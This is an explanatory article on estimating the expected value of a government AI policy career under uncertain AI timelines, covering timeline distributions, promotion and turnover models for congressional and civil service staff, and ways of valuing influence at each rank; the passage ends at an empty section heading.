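# Estimating the expected value of a government AI policy career under uncertain AI timelines

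## What the models estimate and the terms they use

An expected-value estimate of a government AI policy career is a calculation of how much good a person can expect to do by working on artificial intelligence in government, given uncertainty about how far they will rise and how soon AI will transform the world. People use such estimates to choose between jobs. Typically, a graduate is choosing between a junior government post, where she will have little say for some years and perhaps a great deal in fifteen, and work that has influence immediately, such as AI policy research at a think tank. The government post may be much the better choice if transformative AI is twenty years away, but if it is only three years away, she may have little influence before it arrives.

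In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay, the philosopher Toby Ord lists rising through the ranks of a government among the work that produces results only after several years, along with finishing a PhD and founding a research field. Over a three-year horizon, Ord expects quicker options to beat most of them. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's May 2026 interview with Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a new graduate and a senior official have very different leverage, so two people with the same view of AI can reasonably make different plans.

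"Transformative AI" here means AI that changes the world enough to disrupt plans made for the period before it. Ord's examples of the threshold are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursued goals that people did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chooses this threshold because it is the one that matters for planning a career. Other forecasters set different thresholds, so a forecast date means little unless its threshold is also given.

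### Rank, and why influence rises with it

Most people who work on policy in a legislature are staff of its elected members. The US Senate Employment Office's guide describes these jobs by level of experience. Entry-level staff, with up to two years' experience, answer telephones, lead tours and process mail. People with two to four years of policy experience manage a small portfolio of issues, draft amendments and brief the senator before hearings. More senior posts call for five to ten years. The most senior legislative staffer sets the senator's legislative priorities and reviews everything the other legislative staff produce. According to the University of Virginia's guide to careers on Capitol Hill, the chief of staff, who runs the office, generally has at least ten years' experience in Congress. Committees also have their own staff. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes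 them as more deeply involved in writing legislation than a member's personal staff, and their jobs as harder to get.

80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) counts about 370,000 federal employees in Washington. Above them are some 7,000 posts in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the career bureaucracy, filled mostly by people who have worked their way up. Above those are about 4,000 political appointees, whom the president, the vice president or agency heads select, often from industry, universities or think tanks. Appointees shape strategy, and career officials carry out policies. Appointees nearly always need ties to the governing party, and they leave when the administration does, while career officials stay on.

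Elected office has ranks too. *Becoming a Member of Parliament* lists those in the British House of Commons, from backbencher (an MP with no post beyond the seat) through parliamentary private secretary (a minister's aide in Parliament) and junior minister to secretary of state and prime minister. People also move between career ladders. 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffer* illustrates where such jobs can lead with George Tenet, who began as a legislative assistant in Congress and became Director of Central Intelligence.

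Influence generally rises with rank because senior people command staff and money, choose which issues get attention, and have fewer superiors who can overrule them. When a junior aide drafts a memo, someone above her decides whether anyone else reads it. But elected officials are generalists who rely heavily on specialists, so 80,000 Hours thinks even people in fairly junior posts can make a large difference. A model therefore assigns some value to every rank and much more to the top ranks.

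That number is the *rank value*, the impact a person has per year at a given level of seniority compared with whoever would otherwise hold the post. Even a senior post has a rank value of zero if the next candidate would have made all the same decisions.

### Terms for an uncertain future

*Expected value* is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Ord gives the example of a book that needs about five years to have an effect. He estimates a roughly 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time and make the book worthless. The book's expected value is therefore 80% of its full value (0.8 times the full value, plus 0.2 times zero).

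A *timeline distribution* is the set of probabilities a person assigns to transformative AI arriving in each future year, and to it never arriving. A rough example is 30% in the next five years, 45% in the fifteen after that, and 25% later or never.

The *mode* of a distribution is its single most likely year, and the *median* is the year by which the probability reaches 50%. The two can differ by years. Ord reports a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and his median is 2030.

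A *tail* is the part of a distribution far from its middle. Kokotajlo's median forecast is four years, but he gives a 10% chance of arrival within one year (the early tail) and a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years (the late tail). The median alone doesn't show either tail.

The *hazard rate* is the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. In a reply to the forum writer tlevin's *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (2022), Todd calculated that a hazard rate of about 3.5% a year gives a 50% chance of arrival within twenty years, since the chance of no arrival in that time is 0.965^20, or about 0.49. The yearly probabilities in a timeline distribution are different because they account for the chance that AI has already arrived. With a constant hazard rate of 5%, the probability of arrival is 5% in the first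 year but 4.75% in the second, because there is a 5% chance that it arrived in the first.

### The two basic formulas

Both formulas use the same ingredients, with t for the year and r for the rank:

- S(t) is the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived when year t begins.
- a(t) is the chance that it arrives during year t, so the hazard rate is a(t) divided by S(t).
- p(r,t) is the chance of holding rank r in year t, supposing that transformative AI has not yet arrived.
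- v(r) is the rank value.

In an *accumulation model*, impact adds up year by year until transformative AI arrives or the career ends. For each year, take the value of each rank times the chance of holding it, and add these up over the ranks. Multiply the result by the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived, then add up the years:

EV = Σₜ S(t) × [ Σᵣ p(r,t) × v(r) ]

This suits work in which each year makes its own contribution, such as a steady run of better-drafted rules. In a *decisive-moment model*, only the rank held when transformative AI arrives counts. The sum is the same except that the chance of arrival in that year replaces the chance that it has not yet arrived:

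EV = Σₜ a(t) × [ Σᵣ p(r,t) × v(r) ]

Here v(r) is the value of holding rank r at the critical time, no longer an amount per year. This reflects an old worry about policy careers. In *Working in US AI policy*, 80,000 Hours warns that a person must already be in an influential position when AI is advanced enough that the key decisions have to be made, and that reaching such a position can take a long time.

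This invented example applies both formulas. The graduate enters government at the start of 2027 and plans to stay for twenty years. A junior post has a rank value of 1, a middle post 5 and a senior post 25. To keep the arithmetic easy, the example uses round numbers and replaces single years with five-year periods. Where her chances of holding each rank add up to less than 100%, the remainder is the chance that she has left government, which has a rank value of 0.

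| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Average chance that it has not yet arrived | Chance of junior / middle / senior rank | Expected rank value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 30% | 85% | 100% / 0% / 0% | 1 |
| 2032–2036 | 20% | 60% | 25% / 55% / 0% | 3 |
| 2037–2041 | 15% | 42.5% | 0% / 50% / 10% | 5 |
| 2042–2046 | 10% | 30% | 0% / 40% / 20% | 7 |
| Later or never | 25% | – | – | – |

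If transformative AI never arrived, this career would be worth 5 × (1 + 3 + 5 + 7) = 80 units. In the accumulation model, the first period contributes 5 years × 0.85 × 1 = 4.25 units, and the next three contribute 9, 10.6 and 10.5. The total is about 34.4, so the prospect of transformative AI removes more than half of the career's value. In the decisive-moment model, the sum is 0.30 × 1 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.10 × 7 = 2.35.

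### The break-even rate

To decide whether to take the job, the graduate has to compare 34.4 or 2.35 with an estimate for an alternative. The units are arbitrary, and a job with a large total is still a bad choice if another option has a larger one. The earliest estimates were also meant for comparing careers. 80,000 Hours' *How hard is it to become Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?* (2012), by Carl Shulman, was for readers who thought they might suit politics but wanted to compare it with research or entrepreneurship. In 80,000 Hours' *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician*, Paul Christiano compared politics with taking a highly paid job in finance and giving the money away.

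The *break-even rate* is the constant yearly impact an alternative job would need to match the policy career's expected value. Transformative AI cuts the alternative short as well, so in the accumulation model the rate is the policy career's expected value divided by the expected number of working years before arrival, which is the sum of S(t) over the career. The graduate can expect about 10.9 such years out of her twenty, so her break-even rate is 34.4 divided by 10.9, or about 3.2 units a year. She should enter government if the think-tank job would give her 2 units a year from the first day, but not if it would give her 4.

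For the decisive-moment model, the divisor is the chance that transformative AI arrives during the career, here 75%, so the break-even rate is 2.35 / 0.75, or about 3.1. The two results are nearly equal because the hazard rate in the example stays between 6% and 7% a year, even though the chance of arrival falls from 30% in the first period to 10% in the last. When the hazard rate is constant, a(t) is the same fraction of S(t) every year, so the two sums differ only by that fraction, which cancels in the break-even calculation.

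The two models give different results when the hazard rate changes over time. Suppose the chances of arrival in the four periods rise instead of falling, at 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%, so that the hazard rate increases from about 2% a year to nearly 15%. The break-even rate becomes 3.4 in the accumulation model and 4.9 in the decisive-moment model, because arrival is now most likely when the graduate is most senior. An alternative worth 4 units a year would then beat the government career in the accumulation model but not in the decisive-moment model. Someone who expects arrival to be unlikely in the first decade and much more likely in the second therefore has to decide which model describes impact correctly before using the results to choose between the two options.

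Replacing the distribution with a single date causes a larger error. In the original example, the median falls at the end of 2036. If that date is treated as a fixed deadline, the graduate produces 1 unit a year for five years and 3 units a year for another five, which makes 20 units in ten years and a break-even rate of only 2 units a year. An alternative worth 2.5 units a year would then beat government, but it loses under the full distribution because about 60% of the government career's expected value comes after 2036, which the deadline excludes.

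The break-even rate assumes that the alternative career has the same value every year. This may not hold, since researchers get better at research and think tanks have senior posts too. If the alternative also becomes more valuable with experience, its yearly values should go through the same formula so that the two totals can be compared.

### Where the models came from

The 2012 and 2014 estimates did not include AI. Shulman estimated the odds that a politically ambitious Oxford student would enter Parliament or become prime minister, and Christiano converted such odds into the amount of public money the student might expect to influence. The 2022 forum exchange introduced timelines. In it, tlevin estimated the *cost of delay*, the share of a career's expected impact lost by starting it one year later, and Todd objected that tlevin had treated a median as a certainty. Work from 2026 uses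 full probability distributions over timelines. It includes Ord's essay and Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which weights the probability of each timeline by *leverage*, or how much one person's work changes the outcome in a given period or timeline, compared with others. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) combines leverage with *decision importance*, the share of the decisions affecting how AI turns out that are made in a given period. It therefore drops the assumption in both basic formulas that work has no value after transformative AI arrives.

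## Estimating the chance of reaching each rank by a given year

Both basic formulas use p(r,t), the chance of holding each rank in each year if transformative AI has not yet arrived. To estimate it, a person usually starts by choosing a *reference class*, a group of people who resemble her. She then finds out how many of them reached each rank, excludes those who never tried, and works out how long the others took. The 2012 estimate for British politics follows all of these steps except the last.

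### The odds of entering Parliament

Shulman, writing for 80,000 Hours, started with the whole British population before narrowing the reference class. Britain had about 62 million people and 650 MPs in 2010, so about 1 in 96,000 Britons was an MP. The chance of ever becoming one is higher because MPs are replaced over time. Shulman added 906 living former MPs and a larger number of living people who would win seats later, for a total of at least 3,100.

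| Reference class | Chance of ever becoming an MP | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any Briton | 1 in 20,000 | About 3,100 past, present and future MPs among 62 million people |
| Oxford graduate | 1 in 500 | 102 MPs from a university that awards about 3,100 first degrees a year |
| Graduate of Oxford's Philosophy, Politics and Economics course | 1 in 125, or 1 in 108 without foreign students | 35 MPs from a course that admits 239 students a year |
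| Former student-union president who seeks office | Perhaps 1 in 3 | 4 MPs among 22 former presidents |

The Oxford figure assumes that about 6 of each year's graduates will serve. With 102 Oxford MPs in the Commons at once, that implies an average stay of 17 years. If MPs stayed only ten years, filling the same seats would take about 10 graduates a year, and the odds would improve to about 1 in 300. Higher turnover raises the chance of reaching a rank because each person holds it for less time.

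To find people who had actually tried, Shulman looked at student politics. He searched online for the later careers of 11 former presidents of Oxford's student government and 11 of the Oxford Union, a debating society, starting from 1974. By his count, ten had pursued politics in some form, and four of those became MPs. He found no trace of four others and assumed that half of them had sought office and failed, which gives four successes in 12 attempts, or 1 in 3.

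The success rate depends heavily on who counts as having tried. Only six of the 22 presidents clearly stood for Parliament, and two-thirds of those six succeeded, compared with less than a fifth of all 22. Even if 12 is the right number of attempts, the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 65%.

The choice of class also involves hindsight. Shulman picked these two organisations because their leaders had a reputation for going into politics, which came from past successes. He would probably not have thought of a student society whose leaders were equally ambitious but less successful. The presidents had also already won a competitive election. A student who only hopes to become president has to multiply the 1 in 3 by her chance of winning, or use a broader class. Shulman himself expected lower odds for a politically focused student with less proven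 skill.

He gave a former union president who was already an MP up to a 1 in 100 chance of becoming prime minister, partly because 9 of the 13 prime ministers since 1940 had studied at Oxford. Multiplying this by the 1 in 3 chance of becoming an MP gives 1 in 300, the top of his range of 1 in 300 to 1 in 500 for a president still at Oxford. The evidence for this estimate is much weaker than for the MP estimate, because Britain had had only 21 prime ministers since 1901 and none of the 22 people in the sample became one.

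Estimating the odds from the backgrounds of people who succeeded produces a larger error. 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* reports that 102 of the 535 members of the 114th Congress, nearly 1 in 5, had once been congressional staffers. It estimates that a random former staffer has a 1 in 330 chance of ever winning a seat. Someone who mistook the first figure for the second would overrate a staffer's chances about sixtyfold. The 1 in 330 figure is too low for a staffer who intends to run, since it includes staffers who never wanted to.

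### From lifetime odds to yearly odds

Lifetime odds don't show when people reach a rank or how long they stay there. Among Shulman's four MPs, Matthew Taylor entered the Commons two years after his student presidency and John Grogan 15 years after his. Under the running example's timeline distribution, a person who starts in 2027 and needs two years to win a seat has an 88% chance of winning it before transformative AI. If she needs 15 years, the chance is 35%, though her lifetime odds in a world without transformative AI could be the same in both cases. Length of service also varies. Taylor sat for 23 years, while another of the four, Colin Moynihan, sat for nine.

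A promotion model supplies the missing detail. It gives every rank three yearly probabilities, which add up to 100%: staying at that rank, rising to the next one, and leaving. The chance of holding a rank next year is then:

p(r, t+1) = p(r, t) × stay(r) + p(r−1, t) × rise(r−1)

The first term covers people who already hold the rank and keep it, and the second covers people who rise into it from the rank below. Starting with a 100% chance of a junior post in the first year, we can use the formula to calculate the chances for each later year in turn.

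### Rates for congressional staff

Congress is a good place to look for these probabilities because it publishes its payroll. Thomas and Clein analysed interviews with 74 congressional staffers for the company Leadership Connect. They list the usual titles on the legislative ladder, from lowest to highest, as staff assistant, legislative correspondent, legislative assistant, legislative director and chief of staff.

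Congressional staff leave quickly. In *Congressional Brain Drain*, Furnas and LaPira surveyed nearly 800 staffers in 2017 and 2019 and report an average tenure on Capitol Hill of 3.1 years. If people leave at a constant rate, about 28% go each year. About 65% of staffers planned to leave Congress within five years, which implies a lower rate of about 19% a year.

Payroll data give a similar range. Axios' *House staffer turnover hit decades high in 2021* (2022) reports that House offices had to replace staff who earned 28% of total salaries in 2021, up from 18% in 2020. These figures come from LegiStorm, which tracks congressional staff. LegiStorm counts people as departed when they leave one member's office, even for another's, so its turnover index overstates how many people leave Congress. For 2025, LegiStorm's *Congress and state legislatures 2025 in review* gives an index of 0.29 for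 the Senate and 0.72 for the House. The House figure is so far above the earlier ones that it probably reflects a different way of averaging, so using it in a model would be unwise.

Estimating the chance of promotion requires data on individual posts. The Congressional Research Service recorded how long staff in House members' offices had held their posts on 31 March of each year from 2006 to 2016. *Staff Tenure in Selected Positions in Senators' Offices, 2006-2016* (Petersen and Eckman, 2016) reports the same data for Senate staff.

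| Post | House: average years in post | House: in post under a year | Senate: average years in post | Senate: in post under a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant | 1.7 | 52% | 1.7 | 55% |
| Legislative correspondent | 1.1 | 61% | 1.3 | 58% |
| Legislative assistant | 1.7 | 41% | 2.1 | 35% |
| Legislative director | 2.3 | 34% | 2.9 | 26% |
| Chief of staff | 3.7 | 22% | 3.4 | 21% |

The share of staff who have held a post for under a year can be used to estimate the share who give it up each year. If the number of posts is stable, each newcomer has replaced someone, so the two shares are roughly equal. For example, about 40% of House legislative assistants give up the post each year. This includes promotions, because time in post is counted from a person's last change of title. Around 20% of assistants leave Congress each year. That leaves at most 20% who are promoted, because some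 of the others only move sideways.

Committee staff stay longer. The Congressional Research Service found that professional staff members on Senate committees, who do much of the policy work, had been in their posts for 3.5 years on average, and only 25% had been there for less than a year.

### A worked example

Suppose that each year 20% of people at every rank leave Congress and another 30% of junior staff are promoted to a middle post. Half of junior staff then leave their posts each year, which is consistent with the 50% to 60% who leave the lowest posts annually. The example assumes that 10% of middle staff are promoted each year, well below the 20% ceiling, because one legislative director manages several assistants and they can't all succeed her. The table shows the chance of each outcome for someone who starts in a junior post.

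| Start of year | Junior | Middle | Senior | Left Congress | Senior, if only 5% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 25% | 36% | 3% | 36% | 3% |
| 5 | 6% | 27% | 8% | 59% | 12% |
| 7 | 2% | 15% | 9% | 74% | 21% |
| 11 | 0% | 4% | 7% | 89% | 31% |

The 36% chance of holding a middle post in year 3 combines a 21% chance of holding one in year 2 and staying (30% × 70%) with a 15% chance of being junior in year 2 and rising (50% × 30%).

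Of the people who leave a junior post, 60% are promoted to a middle one, and of those who leave a middle post, a third are promoted to a senior one. In the long run, then, 1 in 5 entrants reaches a senior post (0.6 × 0.33 ≈ 0.2). But people also leave senior posts, so the chance of holding one in any particular year never gets much above 9%. Using the lifetime figure of 20% for every year after the seventh would more than double the estimated value of the senior rank.

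The last column changes only the leaving rate, and by year 11 the chance of a senior post is more than four times as high. So a user of the model should first decide what counts as leaving. The 20% rate is for leaving Congress, and many people who leave stay in the public sector. *Congressional Brain Drain* reports that 55% of staffers want to continue in the public sector, and more than half of those plan to work outside Congress. LegiStorm's *Revolving door in Congress* counts 866 other departures, of members and staffers who moved into lobbying in 2025. A person who would take a job at a federal agency after Congress, but never a lobbying job, should use a rate well under 20%.

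The average departure rate includes both people who always meant to leave after two years and people who want a career in government. If she is in the second group, she will probably stay longer than average. She should still assume some chance of leaving, since some people who intended to stay will have burned out, lost their jobs when their employer lost an election, or needed a better salary.

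### The career civil service

The graduate in the running example has a 60% chance of still being in government 15 to 20 years after entering. That implies a leaving rate of only about 3% a year, so she looks much more like a career official than a congressional staffer. But 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step towards influence on AI policy, because reaching a senior role usually takes a long time.

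Counting vacancies gives a rough check on estimated civil service promotion rates. If each senior executive stays for seven years, about 1,000 of the 7,000 posts in the Senior Executive Service open each year, or one for every 370 federal employees in Washington. The average employee therefore has about a 5% chance of entering the Senior Executive Service over twenty years, and appointments from outside would lower this. The running example gives the graduate a 20% chance of holding senior rank in her last five years, so if "senior" means the Senior Executive Service, she has to do several times better than the average employee. That is possible for an ambitious graduate with a policy degree, since most federal employees are not in her position, but she needs a narrower reference class to support the estimate.

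The best reference class is everyone who joined in the same year. A British graduate could find out how many of a single year's entrants to the Fast Stream, the civil service's accelerated scheme for graduates, had entered the Senior Civil Service within five, ten and fifteen years. Those proportions would give p(r,t) directly and would already account for people who left. Data on the ages at which today's senior officials reached that rank would leave out everyone who never reached it.

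### Elections, new administrations and cuts

Political jobs end in batches, which a constant leaving rate doesn't capture. When a member of Congress loses an election, the staff lose their jobs. According to OPB's *More than 10% of Congress won't return to their seats after 2026* (2025), 54 members had announced their departures by the end of 2025, a modern record for that point before an election. Each departure closes an office, but the successor has to hire new staff, which helps people looking for their first job in January 2027.

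How long staff stay in a post may depend heavily on their employer's electoral position. In Petersen and Eckman's figures, about 25 Senate chiefs of staff were in their first year in the post in March 2011, just after newly elected senators took office. A year later 21 remained, then 17, 14, 10 and 8, a loss of about 20% a year. The 12 chiefs of staff who were new in March 2012 left much faster, with 6 remaining after one year, 3 after two and 2 after three. Many of the first group probably worked for senators starting six-year terms, while some of the second probably worked for senators who left after the 2012 election. The groups are small, and the counts are imprecise because they come from percentages in each year's table, not from tracking individuals. One later group appears to grow from 6 to 9.

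McCrain (2020), in *Labor Markets, Policymaking, and Representation in Congress*, finds that more skilled and experienced staff choose offices with greater electoral security. So if staff in safe offices have longer and better careers, part of the difference comes from their skill and experience. A new entrant who joins a safe office gains the security but shouldn't expect to do as well as they do.

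For political appointments, p(r,t) is the chance that she is senior enough for the job, times the chance that her party is in power, times the chance that she is chosen. 80,000 Hours' *US electoral politics* notes that the presidency has changed parties in each of the last three elections. A Democrat who enters policy work in 2027 has essentially no chance of a political appointment until January 2029. After that, her party has perhaps a 50% chance of being in power in any given year. Elected office also involves delays after a win, because Congress assigns committee places and floor time partly by seniority.

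Turnover figures for appointees can include promotions as well as departures. NPR's *Less personnel drama but still sky high turnover one year into Trump's new term* (2026) quotes Kathryn Dunn Tenpas of the Brookings Institution, who puts turnover among senior White House staff at about 10% in the first year of the six presidents before Trump. By April 2026 the figure for Trump's second term was 32%, or 22 of 68 people, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump White House sees high turnover rate in second term* (2026). The 22 include people who were promoted, and Tenpas told NPR that most of the first-year changes were promotions, which belong under "rise" in a promotion model.

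Resignations are a better guide to the leaving rate. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's second administration experiences highest turnover in recent history* cites a Partnership for Public Service analysis, which found that 27 Senate-confirmed officials, or 11.4%, resigned in the first 18 months of the term. That is about 8% a year, the highest rate in recent history but still far below the rate for congressional staff. Nearly all the remaining appointees leave when the administration ends, after four or eight years.

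Staff cuts remove the posts themselves. Keith (2026) reports that the Trump administration greatly reduced the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy across government, over the year to January 2026. A White House official described this as a deliberate move towards more top-down foreign policy. Keith also reports significant turnover among career officials at the State, Justice and Defense Departments, who are not included in the Brookings count of White House staff. Leaving rates from quieter decades are therefore too low for someone who enters a federal agency now. A hiring freeze instead sets the chance of entry to zero while it lasts, which delays every later rank by the length of the freeze.

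### Ways to start higher up

People with expertise can skip the lowest ranks. Fellowships such as TechCongress place technologists and other specialists directly in congressional offices, although Thomas and Clein note that such programmes typically require professional experience. *Congressional staffing* describes a second route, where people build expertise through a graduate degree, industry or a federal agency and then take a more senior job, for instance on a committee. Few people with strong technical backgrounds apply to work in Congress, so those who do have an advantage. *US electoral politics* says that fewer than 10% of House members in recent years had a background in science or engineering. Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI, chairs the House's bipartisan AI task force.

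We can compare these routes using the promotion model and the congressional rates above. Someone who enters at the middle rank has a 15% chance of holding a senior post after two years and a 17% chance after four. If a two-year master's degree were certain to lead to a middle post, its holder would have a 15% chance of senior rank at the start of year 5, counting from today, compared with 8% for someone who went straight into a junior post. With the same guarantee, someone who took a five-year PhD would not overtake the direct entrant until year 7, when their chances would be 10% and 9% respectively. The PhD holder's lead would grow after that.

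No degree guarantees a middle post. If only half of the master's graduates got one and the rest found no job in government, the master's degree would lose its advantage in year 5. In the running example, there is also a 30% chance that transformative AI arrives in the first five years, when the PhD student would still be at university.

### Fast risers as evidence

Guides to policy careers often describe people who rose quickly. *Congressional staffing* describes how Julie Chon spent six years in finance, volunteered on a presidential campaign in 2004, and used the contacts she made there to join the staff of the Senate Banking Committee, where she helped shape financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. It also describes how Senator David Boren promoted George Tenet over more senior colleagues to run the staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and later recommended him to Bill Clinton's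 transition team.

Such stories are good evidence that people can rise fast and of how it happens. Chon's expertise suddenly became valuable, and Tenet had a powerful patron. But the stories are poor evidence of how often it happens. Suppose 5,000 people pass through junior posts in a decade. If 1 in 10 of them rose that fast, there would be 500 such careers to write about, and if 1 in 500 did, there would still be 10. Someone writing a career guide could find three examples either way, so the graduate learns almost nothing about the true rate from reading them.

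Larger collections of interviews have the same weakness. The staffers interviewed by Leadership Connect often credited their promotions to visible initiative, such as covering a vacancy or taking on an extra policy area, rather than to time served. All 74 had got a job in Congress, one after applying for more than 100 positions. The interviews don't include people who made 100 applications and gave up, and they don't show how many staffers took on extra work and weren't promoted. Initiative may well help, but before raising her estimate of her own promotion rate, the graduate would need to know how much more often staffers who showed initiative were promoted than those who didn't.

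## Putting a value on influence at each rank

Both basic formulas multiply the chance of holding each rank by its rank value. The running example uses invented rank values of 1, 5 and 25. Better figures are hard to find because nobody directly measures the influence of individual officials. Published estimates use different units, and the choice of unit limits which careers a person can compare.

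### Units of influence

The most concrete unit is *public money directed*, the amount of government spending that a person can shift to causes she thinks are better. Government employees told 80,000 Hours about several occasions when one staffer on an appropriations committee, which decides how much federal agencies may spend, raised or cut an agency's budget by about $100 million or more. One senior employee thought that an extra $100 million for great government programmes was worth about as much as $50 million for similar programmes outside government. For comparison, 80,000 Hours mentions foundation programme officers, who influence up to $10–20 million a year, and the most successful quantitative traders, who make around $10 million.

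These stories probably overstate the staffers' influence, since people remember and retell successes. A staffer who brings about one $100 million change in a ten-year career moves an average of $10 million a year. After the halving, that is $5 million a year, half of what the trader makes.

Measuring influence by the public money someone moves also leaves out much of AI policy. Someone who drafts a rule that makes AI companies report safety incidents may move almost none. Staff on authorising committees, which set agencies' tasks and powers, have less influence over budgets than appropriations staff, but they can direct what agencies do. This measure may therefore undervalue their jobs.

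The effects of rules, spending and research can all be measured as a *change in the probability of a bad outcome*, such as an AI catastrophe, so this unit can be used to compare an official with a safety researcher. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), a forum post by a first-year university student, uses it to value a research career. The student starts with a probability of catastrophe, assumes that it falls by 5% of its current level each time total research effort doubles, and works out one researcher's share of that effort. The result is equivalent to donating about $5 million a year to global health charities. In May 2026 the student added a correction. The post had used a probability of 0.75% and credited it to the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose 2022 estimate was actually 25%. In this model, the benefit of research is proportional to the probability of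 catastrophe, so using 25% would make the benefit about 33 times larger.

Unclear definitions can cause large errors too. If the risk is 20%, a relative cut of 10% removes 2 percentage points and an absolute cut of 10% removes 10 points, so confusing the two changes the benefit fivefold. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* also distinguishes the risk in one period from the cumulative risk over many. A risk of 2% a year for twenty years gives a cumulative risk of 33.2%, and an official who halves the yearly risk for a single year lowers the cumulative risk only to 32.6%.

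A comment on Jordan Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022) objects to dividing a field's effect by the number of people in it. Suppose that 500 people would reduce the risk by 8 points and 1,000 people by 10. The 1,000 people average 0.01 points each, but the second 500 add only 0.004 each, which is the better estimate of what a newcomer would add.

A reduction in risk can be given a dollar value. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person. At that rate, a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of death is worth $10 per person, or $3 billion for a country of 300 million. This doesn't help estimate how much a particular official reduces the risk, which is the harder step.

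The running example expresses value in *multiples of a junior post*. This unit is enough to compare routes within government, such as going straight into a junior post or taking a master's degree first. To compare government with an outside job, the graduate first has to value that job in the same unit, for instance by asking how many years as a junior official she would exchange for one year at the think tank.

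### The 2014 estimate, factor by factor

In 2014, Christiano estimated for 80,000 Hours how much British government spending a capable, motivated graduate of Oxford's Philosophy, Politics and Economics (PPE) course could expect to influence by trying for elected office.

| Factor | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UK public spending in 2013 | £720 billion | Data |
| MPs' and ministers' share of influence on policy | 1/8 | Judgement |
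| Share of spending that policy determines | 1/2 | Judgement |
| PPE graduates' share of influence among MPs and ministers | 1/6 | Data on who holds office, and judgement about how to weigh ministers against MPs |
| One such graduate's share of her year group's influence | 1/50 | Size of the course, and conversations with students |
| **Influence before discounts** | **£150 million** | |
| Discount for the difficulty of finding allies | 1/4 to 1 | Judgement |
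| Discount for the difficulty of steering indirect influence | 1/5 to 1/2 | Judgement |
| **Influence after discounts** | **£7.5–75 million** | |

The 1/8 comes from halving three times. Christiano gives half of all influence on policy to voters. He splits the remainder equally between party politics and a group made up of bureaucrats, regulators and international bodies. Half of the party politics share goes to MPs and others on the same career track. He found no credible research on these proportions and relied loosely on a few political memoirs, the news and a textbook. The further 1/2 allows for civil servants' freedom to decide how to spend a budget. The two factors multiply to 1/16, which leaves £45 billion a year under the influence of MPs and ministers.

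The next two factors have a firmer basis. About 5% of MPs had studied PPE at Oxford, compared with 20–25% of the cabinet and the shadow cabinet (the opposition's counterparts to ministers). If MPs held all the influence, the right share would be 5% and the estimate before discounts would be £45 million. If cabinet-level politicians held it all, 25% would give £225 million. Christiano chose the middle of the range, about 15%, and used 1/6 in the calculation. For the 1/50, he started with about 200 British students in each year of the course and guessed from conversations that between a fifth and a third were committed to a political career, which gives 40 to 67 serious competitors. Multiplying £45 billion by 1/6 and 1/50 gives £150 million.

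The discounts depend on what the graduate wants. Someone with unusual aims has to bargain for support with current colleagues and with successors who may undo her work, so Christiano halves the estimate of her influence twice. Much of a politician's influence also works through precedents and norms, which are hard to direct at a specific project. The estimated value is about £75 million for a graduate who wants something broad, such as more evidence-based policy, and about £7.5 million for one who wants money for a particular organisation.

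Christiano estimates the error at a factor of ten or more and expects further research to lower the estimate. He is least certain of the factors that rest on judgement, which are the 1/16 and the discounts. For an average Oxford or Cambridge graduate, his method gives £1.9 million before discounts, one-eightieth of the PPE figure. The gap is partly because most of these graduates never try for office, and he guesses that counting only those who do would raise the figure at least tenfold.

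### From a total to values per rank

The £150 million covers a whole career, although the calculation uses a single year's budget. Over thirty years there are thirty budgets and thirty year groups of PPE graduates, so the number of years cancels. Christiano therefore doesn't need to know how long anyone serves, but the estimate contains no information about when the influence comes, which a timeline model needs.

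We can recover it by dividing the £45 billion among the people who hold office in one year. Suppose, for simplicity, that 25 cabinet ministers and 625 other MPs share all of it.

| Cabinet's share of the £45 billion | Each other MP, per year | Each cabinet minister, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | £54 million | £450 million | 8 to 1 |
| 1/2 | £36 million | £900 million | 25 to 1 |
| 3/4 | £18 million | £1,350 million | 75 to 1 |

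An even split, which is close to Christiano's assumption, gives the same ratio as the senior and junior posts in the running example. If his 1/16 is ten times too high, every amount in the table falls tenfold but the ratios stay the same.

We can also start with a value for the whole career and work backwards. In the running example, the graduate's career is worth 80 units if transformative AI never arrives. If she values that career at £75 million, a year in a junior post, which counts as one unit, is worth about £0.94 million, and a year in a senior post about £23 million. If she values it at £7.5 million, both figures are a tenth as large. The total she picks doesn't affect how the career's value is spread over the years.

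The ratio therefore matters more than the absolute figure for decisions about timing. An error in the absolute figure cancels out when she compares two routes through government, and mostly cancels out when she compares government with a think tank that works through the same officials, but it doesn't cancel out when she compares government with earning money to donate. An error in the ratio affects all these comparisons because it changes how much of the career's value comes late, when transformative AI is more likely to have already arrived.

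### How much influence junior and senior people have

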